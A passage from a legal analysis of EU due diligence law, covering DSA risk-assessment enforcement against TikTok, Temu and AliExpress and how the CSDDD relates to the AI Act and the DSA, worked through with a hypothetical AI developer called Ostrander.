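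### TikTok Lite

The first DSA case that the Commission closed concerned a risk assessment that TikTok had failed to provide. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially among minors.

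In the Commission's view, TikTok should have assessed these effects and submitted a report before the launch. The Commission requested information on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted commitments from TikTok concerning investigation into TikTok Lite Rewards*. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok did not provide an assessment report, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

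On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission closed it by making two commitments from TikTok legally binding. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. Breaking either promise would itself breach the DSA, so the Commission would not need to prove again that the programme was risky.

Fortune (2024) called the outcome the DSA's first major victory. The outcome is less useful as a precedent because the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments without finding a breach, so it never had to decide when a new function has a "critical impact" or how thorough an assessment must be. The facts were also unusually simple because TikTok had submitted no report.

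### Later cases on the quality of an assessment

It takes far longer to show that an existing assessment is poor. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's blue checkmarks, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, rather than the quality of its risk assessment (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

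The Temu decision of 28 May 2026 deals with the quality of a risk assessment. The Commission fined the marketplace €200 million, about 19 months after opening proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail and lacked specific evidence about Temu's own service.

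The Commission collected such evidence itself by buying products anonymously. Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act* reports that many of the chargers the Commission selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or small parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods, and had failed to assess properly how its recommender system and paid influencers could spread them.

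Temu told Jahangir that it was considering its options (*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). It had until 28 August to submit a plan to remedy the breach. The Board then had a month to give an opinion and the Commission another month to decide, so the final decision on the plan would come at about the end of October 2026.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for breaching Articles 34 and 35. AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload, and it had relied on a single indicator that did not show whether illegal products were appearing or returning. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* concludes that staffing is now a legal question as well as a business decision.

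The failures under Article 35 were more practical. Dangerous cosmetics and unsafe toys stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress identified them, and shops it had penalised kept trading, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). Traders could also avoid safety checks by listing a product in the wrong category. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan, so the final decision is due around 20 December.

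Both fines concern illegal products, where the missing definition matters least because other laws determine whether a toy is unsafe and a laboratory can test it. The proceedings against TikTok over addictive design are harder. In preliminary findings of 6 February 2026, the Commission said that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos, can put users into "autopilot mode" and breach the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

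The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports another preliminary finding, that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. Preliminary findings do not establish a breach, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. In the TikTok case, the Commission will have to show that a lawful and popular feature harms people's well-being, which it cannot do by buying samples and testing them in a laboratory.

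## How does company-wide due diligence differ from these risk assessments?

Under the CSDDD, a company must look for harm across its whole business, repair the harm it has caused and press its suppliers to do better. Assessments under the AI Act and the DSA each cover only one model or service, but they are more frequent and, under the AI Act, include technical tests before release. The CSDDD's method comes from two sets of international standards that are older than all three laws.

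### The UN and OECD standards

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not binding, but they set out what a company should do about harm to people, depending on how it is involved. Suppose Ostrander buys its servers from a factory in Malaysia:

- Ostrander causes harm if its own data centre leaks diesel into a village's drinking water. It should stop the leak and repair the damage.
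- It contributes to harm if it doubles an order without moving the deadline and the factory forces its staff to work through the night. It should stop adding to the pressure, use its influence over the factory and help to compensate the workers.
- It is directly linked to harm if the factory, under no pressure from Ostrander, buys metal from a smelter that confiscates migrant workers' passports. It should use what influence it has, but the principles do not expect it to pay for the remedy.

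The principles call this influence "leverage". A buyer that takes half of a factory's output has a lot of leverage, and a small buyer can gain some by acting with other buyers.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has similar standards in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The current edition dates from 2023. The OECD divides due diligence into six steps:

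1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

A company carries out these steps continuously and often at the same time. The guidelines are voluntary for companies, but the governments that support them run National Contact Points, offices where anyone can bring a case against a company. These offices offer mediation and must publish a final statement, but they cannot fine anyone.

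The OECD standards also extend further towards customers than the CSDDD does. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* points out that the 2023 edition covers those who "receive, license, buy or use products or services from the enterprise".

### What the newer guidance on AI adds

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) applies the six steps to AI. Two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026, and Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives 19 February as its publication date. The guidance addresses suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital, companies that build and operate AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them. It does not cover the mining and manufacturing behind the hardware, which are covered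 by separate OECD guidance.

For a developer that already follows the EU's Code of Practice, the most useful additions are probably those on consultation and remedy, which the OECD considers less developed in other AI frameworks. The OECD also allows a company with hundreds of AI systems to consult people above the level of individual products and reserve product-level consultation for high-risk settings, which suits company-level due diligence.

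The OECD's guidance does not attempt a full list of AI's dangers, because the OECD wants it to stay usable as views of the risks change. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, calls this "a serious gap". The Code of Practice has more on how developers can test whether a model would help someone with biological weapons. The OECD also warns companies not to treat its guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law, so following it would not prove compliance with the CSDDD.

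The UN human rights office is working on the same problem through its B-Tech Project, which explains how the Guiding Principles apply to digital technology. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), human rights usually enter the discussion only after a system is in use and has caused harm. B-Tech has responded with a toolkit that covers the whole life of an AI system. On 8 July 2026, it also began working with BSR, a sustainability consultancy, to build due diligence into product design (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). This could bring company-level due diligence closer to the AI Act's checks before release, but the work has only just begun and will not be binding. The UN office also published a separate report on 18 June 2026 about the duties of states (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner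 for Human Rights*).

### The chain of activities

The CSDDD turns much of this into law, but for a narrower set of business relationships. Its "chain of activities" covers the work that direct and indirect suppliers do for a company's goods or services, and the work of other firms that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. It excludes what customers do with the product or service.

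A foreign police force that buys access to Ostrander's model and uses it to track dissidents is therefore outside the chain. Under the OECD Guidelines, though, Ostrander should examine that customer.

The directive also covers Ostrander's "own operations", which include its own decisions. A campaign group could argue that Ostrander itself caused part of the harm by designing a model that made the tracking easy. Article 10 supports this argument by listing changes to design practices among the measures a company may have to take, as does the definition of stakeholders, which includes people directly affected by a company's products. But if every harmful use counted as the company's own operations, the limit on the chain of activities would mean very little. No court has yet had to decide which harmful uses count.

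OECD Watch's *EU* (2026) calls on member states to bring the directive closer to the OECD Guidelines as they transpose it. Article 4 limits how far they can do so, because it forbids national due diligence rules that diverge from the directive on identifying and prioritising harm, most preventive and corrective measures, complaints, monitoring and reporting. Member states may go further than the directive on the due diligence policy, supplier suspension, remedy and consultation.

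### Policy, assessment and priorities: Articles 7 to 9

Ostrander would begin with a due diligence policy, which it must draw up after consulting its employees and their representatives. The policy contains a code of conduct for the group and its business partners and explains how Ostrander will check that they follow it. Ostrander must review the policy at least every 24 months and update it without undue delay after a significant change.

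Article 8 then divides the search for harm into two stages. The first, a scoping exercise, identifies the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. Ostrander must base it "solely on reasonably available information", such as press reports, public databases and earlier complaints. The company therefore cannot start by sending a questionnaire to all its suppliers.

In the second stage, Ostrander assesses in depth the areas it has identified. It may ask a business partner for information only where this is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, Ostrander may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. If Ostrander licensed a model from the frontier laboratory with 300 employees, it would therefore first have to look at what the laboratory had published about its safety work. The laboratory could withhold trade secrets, except for essential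 information that Ostrander needed to identify harm and could justify requesting.

A company that cannot deal with everything at once must set priorities under Article 9, according to severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. The directive gives no formula for combining severity with likelihood. Suppose Ostrander finds these two risks:

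| Risk | Probability | People harmed if it happens | Probability × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced overtime at the server factory | 60% | 4,000 overworked | 2,400 overworked |
| Collapse of a dam at a copper mine further up the chain | 1% | 500 killed | 5 killed |

Multiplying the numbers does not settle the matter, because someone still has to decide how many exhausted workers count as much as one death. The UN principles somewhat favour starting with the mine, since under them companies should first address the most severe harm and harm that delay would make irreversible. Ostrander could probably defend either choice under the CSDDD.

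Once a company has dealt with the most severe and likely harm within a reasonable time, it must address the rest. Article 9(4) protects it from penalties merely for leaving a "less significant" impact unaddressed. The protection would not cover a company that got its priorities badly wrong, but a supervisor would first have to show that the neglected harm was significant.

### Prevention and suspension: Articles 10 and 11

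Article 10 covers harm that may happen, and Article 11 covers harm that is happening. Both require "appropriate measures", which the directive defines as measures that can deal with the harm effectively, match its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company. The choice of measures also depends on whether the company causes the harm alone, causes it jointly with a supplier or subsidiary, or has a supplier that causes it alone. These categories roughly follow the UN's, with "jointly caused" in place of "contributed to".

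For the server factory, Ostrander might need to:

- agree a plan with deadlines and indicators, such as the share of workers who exceed 60 hours a week
- obtain a contractual promise from the factory to follow the code of conduct and to demand the same of its own suppliers
- check that the factory keeps the promise, possibly through an independent verifier
- order earlier or pay more, if its own purchasing practices cause the overtime
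- pay for training or offer finance, if the factory is a small or medium-sized business that could not otherwise meet the terms.

A contractual promise alone would not be enough, because the directive requires measures to verify it. If the supplier is a small or medium-sized business, Ostrander must also offer fair terms and pay for an independent verifier.

If the forced overtime continues, Ostrander must, as a last resort, refuse to sign new contracts with the factory or extend existing ones for as long as the problem lasts. It must also suspend the work concerned if the law governing the contract allows this, and adopt an enhanced plan if that plan can reasonably be expected to succeed. Member states must make suspension possible in contracts under their own law, but they cannot do this for a contract under Malaysian law, so Ostrander would be wise to write a right of suspension into that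 contract from the start.

Suspension can hurt the people it is meant to help, because 4,000 workers might lose their income if the factory closed. Ostrander must therefore first compare the harm from suspending with the harm it is trying to stop, and need not suspend if suspension would do manifestly more damage. In that case, it must keep monitoring the factory and be ready to justify its decision to the supervisor. It does not face penalties or liability merely for staying with the factory while the enhanced plan can reasonably be expected to work.

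The directive does not require Ostrander to end the relationship permanently, so Ostrander can keep the influence over the factory that it would lose by leaving. But a supplier can prolong the process by offering one promising plan after another, and Ostrander has a commercial reason to believe the promises.

### Remedy, consultation and complaints: Articles 12 to 14

A company that has caused harm, alone or jointly, must provide a remedy. As far as possible, the remedy should put people in the position they would have been in without the harm, in proportion to the company's part in it. Ostrander might have to pay for clean water and medical care after the diesel leak, and reimburse the local authority for the clean-up. If a supplier alone caused the harm, Ostrander may help voluntarily or press the supplier to pay.

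Ostrander therefore owes the factory workers a remedy if its deadline jointly caused the overtime, but not if the factory would have demanded the overtime anyway. Ostrander makes the first judgment on this itself, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the deadline was not a cause.

Article 13 requires the company to consult the people concerned when it gathers information, draws up prevention and corrective plans, and decides on a remedy. These people include trade unions, employees of the group and its business partners, and individuals or communities whom the business directly affects. They can ask for more information, and the company must give written reasons if it refuses. It must also protect them from retaliation. Article 13 does not list the decision to suspend a supplier as an occasion for consultation, even though the supplier's workers may have the most to lose from a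 suspension.

The complaints procedure in Article 14 gives outsiders more power over the company's agenda. Affected people, those who reasonably fear they might be affected, their representatives and trade unions can complain. Experienced civil society groups can complain about environmental harm. If the complaint is well founded, the law treats the harm as identified, and the company has to act on it under Articles 10 to 12. Ostrander could not then say that its scoping exercise had missed the factory. Complainants can also ask to meet the company's representatives about severe harm. People can submit confidential or anonymous tips through a separate channel.

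### Monitoring and reporting: Articles 15 and 16

A company must check at least every five years whether its measures work. It must check sooner if there is a significant change, or if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its measures have failed or that new risks have arisen. Five years is a long time for an AI developer, so in practice Ostrander would have to rely on these event-based triggers. Releasing a much more capable model would probably count as a significant change, but such triggers are easier to dispute than a fixed date.

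Finally, the company publishes an annual statement on its website, unless EU sustainability reporting rules already apply to it. The Commission has until 31 March 2029 to decide what the statement must contain. It must publish general guidance on due diligence by 26 July 2027. The directive also provides for guidance for particular sectors but sets no deadline, so AI developers may have no guidance specific to their sector when the duties begin in 2029.

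### The three processes side by side

| | CSDDD | AI Act, with the Code of Practice | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | The company, its subsidiaries and its chain of activities | Each general-purpose model with systemic risk | Each designated platform or search engine |
| What triggers an assessment | Being in scope; later a significant change, signs of new risk or a well-founded complaint | A model reaching the systemic-risk category; under the code, its coming release or signs that earlier conclusions no longer hold | Designation; later the launch of a function likely to have a critical impact |
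| Frequency | Monitoring at least every five years; policy review at least every 24 months | No interval in Article 55; under the code, before release and normally every six months for the most capable models | At least once a year |
| Outside audit | None required; independent verification is optional | No compliance audit; the code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | At least once a year |
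| Whose views the company must hear | Workers, trade unions and directly affected people | Article 55 names no one | Article 34 names no one; a recital recommends consulting the groups most affected |
| Duty to repair harm | Yes, if the company caused it alone or jointly | None in Article 55 | None in Articles 34 and 35 |
| Standard of effort | "Appropriate measures", matched to severity and likelihood | State-of-the-art evaluation and mitigation; under the code, risk must be acceptable by criteria the developer sets | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures |

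A company could use many of the same systems to comply with all three laws, such as one risk register and one complaints desk, but it would need a separate assessment for each. Testing whether a model can attack a computer network, for example, does not show how long people work in a factory.

### Repair and leverage against testing and expertise

Due diligence laws around the world include a duty to repair harm less often than any other element of due diligence, according to the OECD's *Mapping social and environmental due diligence legislation*. Neither product-level process includes this duty. If criminals used Ostrander's model to steal a hospital's patient records, Article 55 would not make Ostrander compensate the patients. Fines under the DSA go to public funds, so the parents who bought an unsafe toy on Temu get nothing from them.

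This advantage of the CSDDD is limited for AI, because it applies more clearly to people harmed while a model is being made than to people harmed by the finished model. The duty to repair clearly covers the diesel leak and may cover the overtime. It is much less certain to cover the patients, because the criminals were using the product and the chain of activities excludes such use.

The other large difference is leverage over suppliers. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no duty to examine how a supplier treats its workers, and Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA concern the service itself. Under the CSDDD, Ostrander must use its purchasing power to influence suppliers in places where the EU has no inspectors. How well this works depends on Ostrander's market position. A supplier of advanced chips with more orders than it can fill may ignore Ostrander's code of conduct.

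The CSDDD, however, requires nothing like the AI Act's testing. Ostrander could in principle carry out its in-depth assessment entirely on paper, without trying to make its model misbehave, and it does not have to submit an assessment to its supervisor before a launch. Millions of people could be using a new model before anyone examined it under the CSDDD, although if harm followed, a supervisor could still ask why Ostrander had not foreseen it.

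The regulators also differ in expertise. The AI Office has its own evaluators and a scientific panel, though its team is small. National authorities under the CSDDD will have to deal with mines, farms, clothing factories and software, and few are likely to employ people who can judge whether a test has revealed a model's full abilities. But they may know much more about forced labour than the AI Office does.

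The OECD also distinguishes laws that assess a company's conduct from laws that keep a product off the market unless the risk is negligible, such as some rules on deforestation and forced labour. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a product, but they resemble the laws on conduct because the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

### Do these laws defer too much to companies?

Griffin and Fornasari argue that the CSDDD and the DSA share a defect that better drafting would not fix. Both laws build on enterprise risk management, which companies developed to protect their own commercial interests. Companies use it to find the most profitable balance between the cost of harm and the cost of preventing it, and they take their existing aims as given. A risk manager can recommend hiring more moderators, for instance, but will rarely recommend giving up a profitable business model.

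They also object that risk management presents political questions as technical ones. No expert can settle by measurement whether European shoppers should pay more so that workers elsewhere earn more, because the two groups' interests conflict. Companies must consult outsiders, but they have a stronger reason to listen to groups that can damage their business than to a village with no lawyers or press contacts.

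The vague standards lead regulators, companies and auditors to focus on procedure. A regulator can easily prove that a company produced no assessment, but it struggles to prove that a measure was unreasonable. Companies therefore document their work, and auditors check the documents. Griffin and Fornasari cite TikTok Lite, where the failure was a missing report. They also cite early French judgments under the 2017 duty of vigilance law, in which courts concentrated on whether a company had a proper plan and largely deferred to the company on the plan's contents. They conclude that both laws may do little to reduce the harm itself.

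Parts of the CSDDD's 2026 text support this argument. The five-year monitoring interval, the limits on questions to suppliers and the protection in Article 9(4) all give companies more leeway. The first DSA audits also fit the argument, since they seldom judged the quality of a platform's risk assessment.

However, they overstate their case on purchasing when they write that no article of the CSDDD creates a concrete obligation to reform purchasing practices. In 2024, Article 10(2)(d) already required companies to make "necessary modifications" to their business plans and strategies, including purchasing, design and distribution practices. Article 11 has the same rule for harm that is already happening. These provisions set no minimum price and apply only "where relevant", so a company can often argue that it need not pay more. But the provisions allow a supervisor to treat the company's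 own business model as the source of the harm, which Griffin and Fornasari say risk management avoids.

A procedural duty can produce the evidence for a judgment on substance, which is the best reply to the article's wider argument. The DSA required Temu to write down its risk assessment, so the Commission could check Temu's claims against its own test purchases. In the AliExpress case, the Commission also faulted the safeguards themselves. It fined both companies after the article appeared in November 2025. The CSDDD's complaints procedure and duty of remedy could work similarly, because each starts from harm to particular people and does not depend on how well the company has completed its paperwork.

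Stricter rules on results also have drawbacks. The OECD warns that a company facing a ban on risky products may drop a supplier when another law calls for it to stay and help. For a new technology, the legislature may not know what result to prescribe. Griffin and Fornasari call for more structural economic reform, but their article does not describe an alternative in enough detail to compare.

The reply is still only partly proven. Griffin and Fornasari predicted that enforcement would succeed mainly where regulators relied on cautious readings of the law, and two fines over illegal products fit that prediction. If a final decision against TikTok's addictive design were upheld in court, it would be much stronger evidence against their prediction, because it would affect the company's business model.

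The article does not discuss the AI Act, but the same objection applies to a developer that sets its own limits for acceptable risk. The code's measurable risk tiers only partly solve this problem.

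## When the due diligence directive conflicts with the other two laws, which prevails?

Under Article 1(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), the CSDDD, the AI Act or the DSA can prevail where their duties truly conflict with the directive's. Such conflicts will probably be rare, so a company will usually have to comply with every law that applies to it.

According to BIICL, the clause matters for AI because a company covered by both the AI Act and the CSDDD may argue that it has already done its due diligence by complying with the AI Act. If that argument succeeded, Ostrander could skip much of the CSDDD for its model.

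### What Article 1(3) requires

The first of the article's two sentences makes the CSDDD "without prejudice" to obligations under other EU laws on human, employment and social rights, the environment and climate change. A company therefore cannot use the CSDDD as an excuse to do less under another law. For example, Article 9 lets Ostrander deal with its most severe harms first, but Ostrander could not rely on this to delay reducing a risk to human rights that the AI Act requires it to reduce now.

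The second sentence can disapply part of the CSDDD, but only if:

- a provision of the CSDDD conflicts with a provision of another EU law
- the other law pursues "the same objectives"
- the other law provides for "more extensive or more specific obligations".

Even then, the other law prevails only "to the extent of the conflict", and the rest of the CSDDD still applies. The comparison is between individual provisions, so showing that the AI Act as a whole is more detailed is not enough. The rule never places the CSDDD above another EU law.

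Laws that pursue different objectives could still contain conflicting provisions. Article 1(3) of the CSDDD does not cover such conflicts, so a court would have to use general principles, such as preferring the specific rule to the general one or the later law to the earlier one. Comparing dates would not help much with the CSDDD and the AI Act, since the EU adopted both on 13 June 2024.

Companies will have to obey the national statutes that transpose the CSDDD. If an Irish or German statute transposes the directive faithfully, the underlying conflict with the AI Act would be between two EU laws of equal rank, and Article 1(3) would decide it. Ostrander might argue that the AI Act, as an EU regulation, always overrides a national statute because EU law has primacy over national law, but this argument would probably fail against a faithful transposition.

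Omnibus I left Article 1(3) unchanged but added Article 1(4), under which the CSDDD does not affect EU or national laws on human rights, employment or the environment, other than general due diligence obligations. This confirms that the CSDDD does not reduce a company's duties under more specialised laws, but leaves open whether those laws reduce the company's duties under the CSDDD.

### The laws the drafters had in mind

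The clause predates most of the rules it might now have to be compared with. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* shows that the Commission's February 2022 proposal already contained almost the same wording, without the reference to employment and social rights. The EU adopted the DSA later that year. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came from the European Parliament's June 2023 version, according to MediaLaws' *Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights*.

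Recital 17 of the CSDDD, as adopted in 2024, gives three examples of more specific laws, which are the regulations on conflict minerals, batteries and deforestation. All three set rules for how companies check the supply of particular goods. The conflict minerals regulation, for instance, sets supply chain duties for EU importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. These laws apply much the same method as the CSDDD to a narrower subject, whereas the systemic-risk duties in the AI Act and the DSA do not concern suppliers.

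The recital presents these laws only as examples, so the AI Act and the DSA could still qualify. Their absence is weak evidence that the legislature did not have them in mind, because it could easily have added them. By 2024 the DSA was in force and the AI Act was nearly finished.

### What counts as a conflict

The CSDDD does not define "conflict". The closest guide is the case law on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a general EU ban on misleading and aggressive selling. Article 3(4) of that directive has a similar clause, under which EU rules on specific aspects of unfair practices prevail in a conflict.

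In 2012 the Italian competition authority fined the phone companies Wind EUR 200,000 and Vodafone EUR 250,000 for selling SIM cards with paid internet and voicemail services already switched on, without properly telling the buyers. A regional court annulled the fines because it thought that special telecoms rules applied and that only the telecoms regulator could punish the companies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a much narrower view of conflict in *Wind Tre* (2018). It held that a conflict "goes beyond a mere disparity or simple difference" and exists only when the special rules impose incompatible obligations and leave companies "no margin for discretion". The telecoms rules required certain information in contracts but did not regulate the sale of services that customers had not asked for, so the general ban on such sales still applied. The Court also relied on a clause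 in the telecoms law that left EU consumer protection rules unaffected.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this test on 30 April 2026 in *Lidl Italia*. The Italian authority had fined the supermarket chain Lidl EUR 1 million because its pasta packets emphasised the pasta's Italian origin, although a significant share of the wheat came from elsewhere. Lidl argued that only the EU's food information rules applied. The maximum Italian fine for breaking the relevant food rule was EUR 24,000. The Court accepted that the food rules regulated a specific aspect of unfair practices, but it found no conflict. The two laws complemented each other and could be used to punish different aspects of the same conduct.

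However, the Court added that a practice that meets all the requirements of the food rule "may not, in principle, be prohibited" under the general directive. A specific law can therefore protect a company that fully obeys it, even when the two laws do not conflict.

The Court was interpreting a different directive, so applying these judgments to the CSDDD is an inference. That directive bans certain conduct, while the CSDDD mostly requires companies to make an effort. But the two clauses use the same word in the same way, and the older directive was, if anything, more favourable to special rules. Its preamble states that it applies "only in so far as" no specific EU provisions exist, a limit missing from recital 17 of the CSDDD. If the Court found no conflict under the older directive, it has little reason to find one more easily under the CSDDD.

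On this test, most differences between the three laws are not conflicts. The DSA requires a risk assessment every year and the CSDDD requires monitoring at least every five years, so a company can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. The CSDDD restricts what Ostrander may ask its smaller suppliers, but only for the CSDDD's own in-depth assessment, so Ostrander could still ask a small AI laboratory for documents that it needed under the AI Act. Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 35 of the DSA also leave companies considerable discretion over how they reduce a risk.

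A true conflict could arise if a future EU law prohibited developers from telling anyone except the AI Office about an unrepaired security flaw. Suppose a hospital made a well-founded complaint about such a flaw under Article 14 of the CSDDD, which would entitle it to hear what Ostrander was doing. If Ostrander could not describe its measures without revealing the flaw, it could not obey both laws. The ban would prevail if it also met the other conditions in Article 1(3), but only for that information, and Ostrander would still have to deal with the complaint.

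### Do the AI Act and the DSA pursue the same objectives?

Which law prevails depends on how broadly a court describes their objectives. The AI Act aims to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The DSA aims to create a safe and predictable online environment that protects fundamental rights. Under recital 16 of the CSDDD, companies are to support sustainable development by dealing with harm to human rights and the environment, and the people harmed are to have access to justice.

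A court would probably accept that all three laws share the objective of protecting fundamental rights if it took as broad a view of the CSDDD as the Court of Justice took of the two laws in *Lidl Italia*. The Court found that both aimed to protect consumers from misleading information, even though one centred on consumers' economic interests and the other on health and food safety. A court taking a narrower view could point out that only the CSDDD is about sustainable development. The argument for a shared objective would also be weaker for a risk that mainly concerns public security.

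The third condition is easier to meet, because the other law only has to be more specific. Article 55 of the AI Act is more specific about testing models, and Article 34 of the DSA is more specific about recommender systems and advertising. Neither is more specific than the CSDDD about compensating victims or improving a supplier's working conditions, so neither overrides it on those subjects.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act also have their own clauses on other EU laws. Under recital 9, the AI Act is "without prejudice to existing Union law", in particular on fundamental rights, employment and the protection of workers, and complements that law. The Court gave weight to a similar clause in *Wind Tre*, though that clause was in an article and not, like recital 9, in the preamble. A company could also dispute whether the CSDDD was "existing" law, because the EU adopted it on the same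 day as the AI Act. However, the CSDDD entered into force a week earlier, on 25 July 2024.

Article 2(4) of the DSA is less helpful. It preserves EU laws that regulate "other aspects" of online intermediary services or that specify and complement the DSA, and lists examples such as consumer protection and data protection law. The CSDDD fits this description only loosely because it regulates large companies in general, but the list is open and nothing in Article 2(4) excludes it.

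### Does compliance with the specific law satisfy due diligence?

Some lawyers read the CSDDD as applying only where no more specific law does. Cuatrecasas' *Together with the CS3D, other special regulations establish due diligence obligations* calls it "a general act, superseded by special laws". On this view, a developer that meets the AI Act's requirements has also met its due diligence duties for the model.

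This would spare companies a lot of duplicate work. MediaLaws warned that without coordination, companies could face two impact assessments and two penalties for the same failure, which might breach the rule against punishing someone twice. In *A reduction program with a clear target* (2026), the employers' federation BusinessEurope asks the Commission to let companies reuse assessments made under other laws and to avoid double sanctions.

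Cuatrecasas' summary and BIICL's paraphrase of the clause both omit the requirement that the laws conflict. Because of that requirement, the AI Act does not prevail merely by covering the same risk in more detail. If a company can obey both sets of duties, both apply, and *Wind Tre* suggests that it usually can.

The legislature has also written express rules when it wanted one law to take the place of another. Recital 118 of the AI Act includes a presumption for some models embedded in services regulated by the DSA. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus dealt with an overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation by moving machinery to a different part of the Act's annex, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Article 1(3) of the CSDDD contains no comparable presumption that complying with the AI Act satisfies the directive.

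The view that duties accumulate is therefore the stronger one, but *Lidl Italia* limits it. If the AI Act and the CSDDD require the same thing for the same harm, a company can submit the same evidence under both laws, and if it fully complies with the more specific one, it has a good argument that it should not be found in breach of the general one. That argument does not extend to duties that only the CSDDD contains.

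### A hiring tool that harms applicants

Suppose Ostrander screens job applicants with a tool built on its own model, and the tool gives lower scores to women who have taken career breaks. BIICL asks whether complying with the AI Act is enough in such a case. The Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and from December 2027 Ostrander will have to identify and manage the tool's reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The CSDDD will apply to the same harm from July 2029, because its annex covers unequal treatment in employment, and recruitment is part of Ostrander's own operations.

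The precedence clause does not apply, because Ostrander can comply with both laws. If the tool met every requirement of the AI Act, Ostrander could argue from *Lidl Italia* that a CSDDD supervisor should not fault the tool's design. But Ostrander would still have to accept complaints from rejected applicants and consult the people affected.

It would probably also owe them a remedy, such as compensation or a fresh review of their applications. However, Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026) identifies as an open question whether a company that caused harm must repair it even if it made no procedural mistake in its due diligence.

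The concern raised in MediaLaws about a double assessment is partly misplaced here, because an ordinary private employer does not have to carry out the AI Act's separate fundamental rights impact assessment. That duty, under Article 27, mainly binds public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

If Ostrander sold the tool to a bank, the CSDDD would cover the harm to the bank's applicants only if a supervisor treated the faulty design as part of Ostrander's own operations.

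### Consultation of workers

Ostrander next plans to use AI to rate the performance of its data centre staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but not to consult them. Article 13 of the CSDDD requires the employer to consult them at several stages of due diligence.

Both laws apply on this point, although BIICL suggests that the CSDDD should arguably prevail. An employer that consults its staff can also give them the information the AI Act requires, so Ostrander must do both.

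BIICL also points out that AI could affect the jobs of millions of workers in the EU. Ostrander probably does not have to consult all of them. Consultation under the CSDDD serves to identify and deal with adverse impacts, and losing a job to automation is not by itself an abuse of a human right listed in the annex.

### A supplier's labour abuse

Suppose the contractor in Kenya that labels Ostrander's training data withholds overtime pay. The systemic-risk duties in the AI Act and the DSA do not address withheld pay, so the precedence clause does not apply and the CSDDD applies in full. Ostrander must take the same steps as it would for forced overtime at its server factory.

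The answer could be different for metals. If Ostrander imported tantalum into the EU to make its own electronic components, the conflict minerals regulation might apply. Recital 17 mentions that regulation, so any of its rules that truly conflicted with the CSDDD would prevail. But Ostrander buys finished servers, so it does not have a mineral importer's duties and would have to deal with abuses at the mine under the CSDDD.

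### A model risk already assessed under the AI Act

The overlap is greatest where Ostrander has already assessed the risk that criminals will use its model to break into hospitals and steal patient records. Ostrander must consider that risk again under the CSDDD only if the CSDDD covers the harm. If the criminals' conduct counts only as use of the product, it falls outside the chain of activities, and the CSDDD imposes no further duty.

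If a supervisor treated the model's design as part of Ostrander's own operations, both the CSDDD and the AI Act would cover the risk. They would share the objective of protecting patients' rights, and Article 55 of the AI Act would be more specific. Ostrander could still obey both laws, so Article 1(3) of the CSDDD would not remove its duties under that directive.

Ostrander could use the same test results for its CSDDD assessment. *Lidl Italia* suggests that a national supervisor should normally accept them if Ostrander has met every requirement of Article 55. This may be hard to prove, even for a company that follows the Code of Practice. The supervisor would also have to avoid taking over the Commission's role, since only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

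Article 55 would not replace the CSDDD's rules on consultation, complaints, remedy and the annual statement.

The same reasoning applies to Ostrander's search engine. Its yearly DSA assessment can supply much of the evidence on risks to users' rights, but the DSA does not remove the CSDDD's duty to repair harm.

### No ruling or guidance yet

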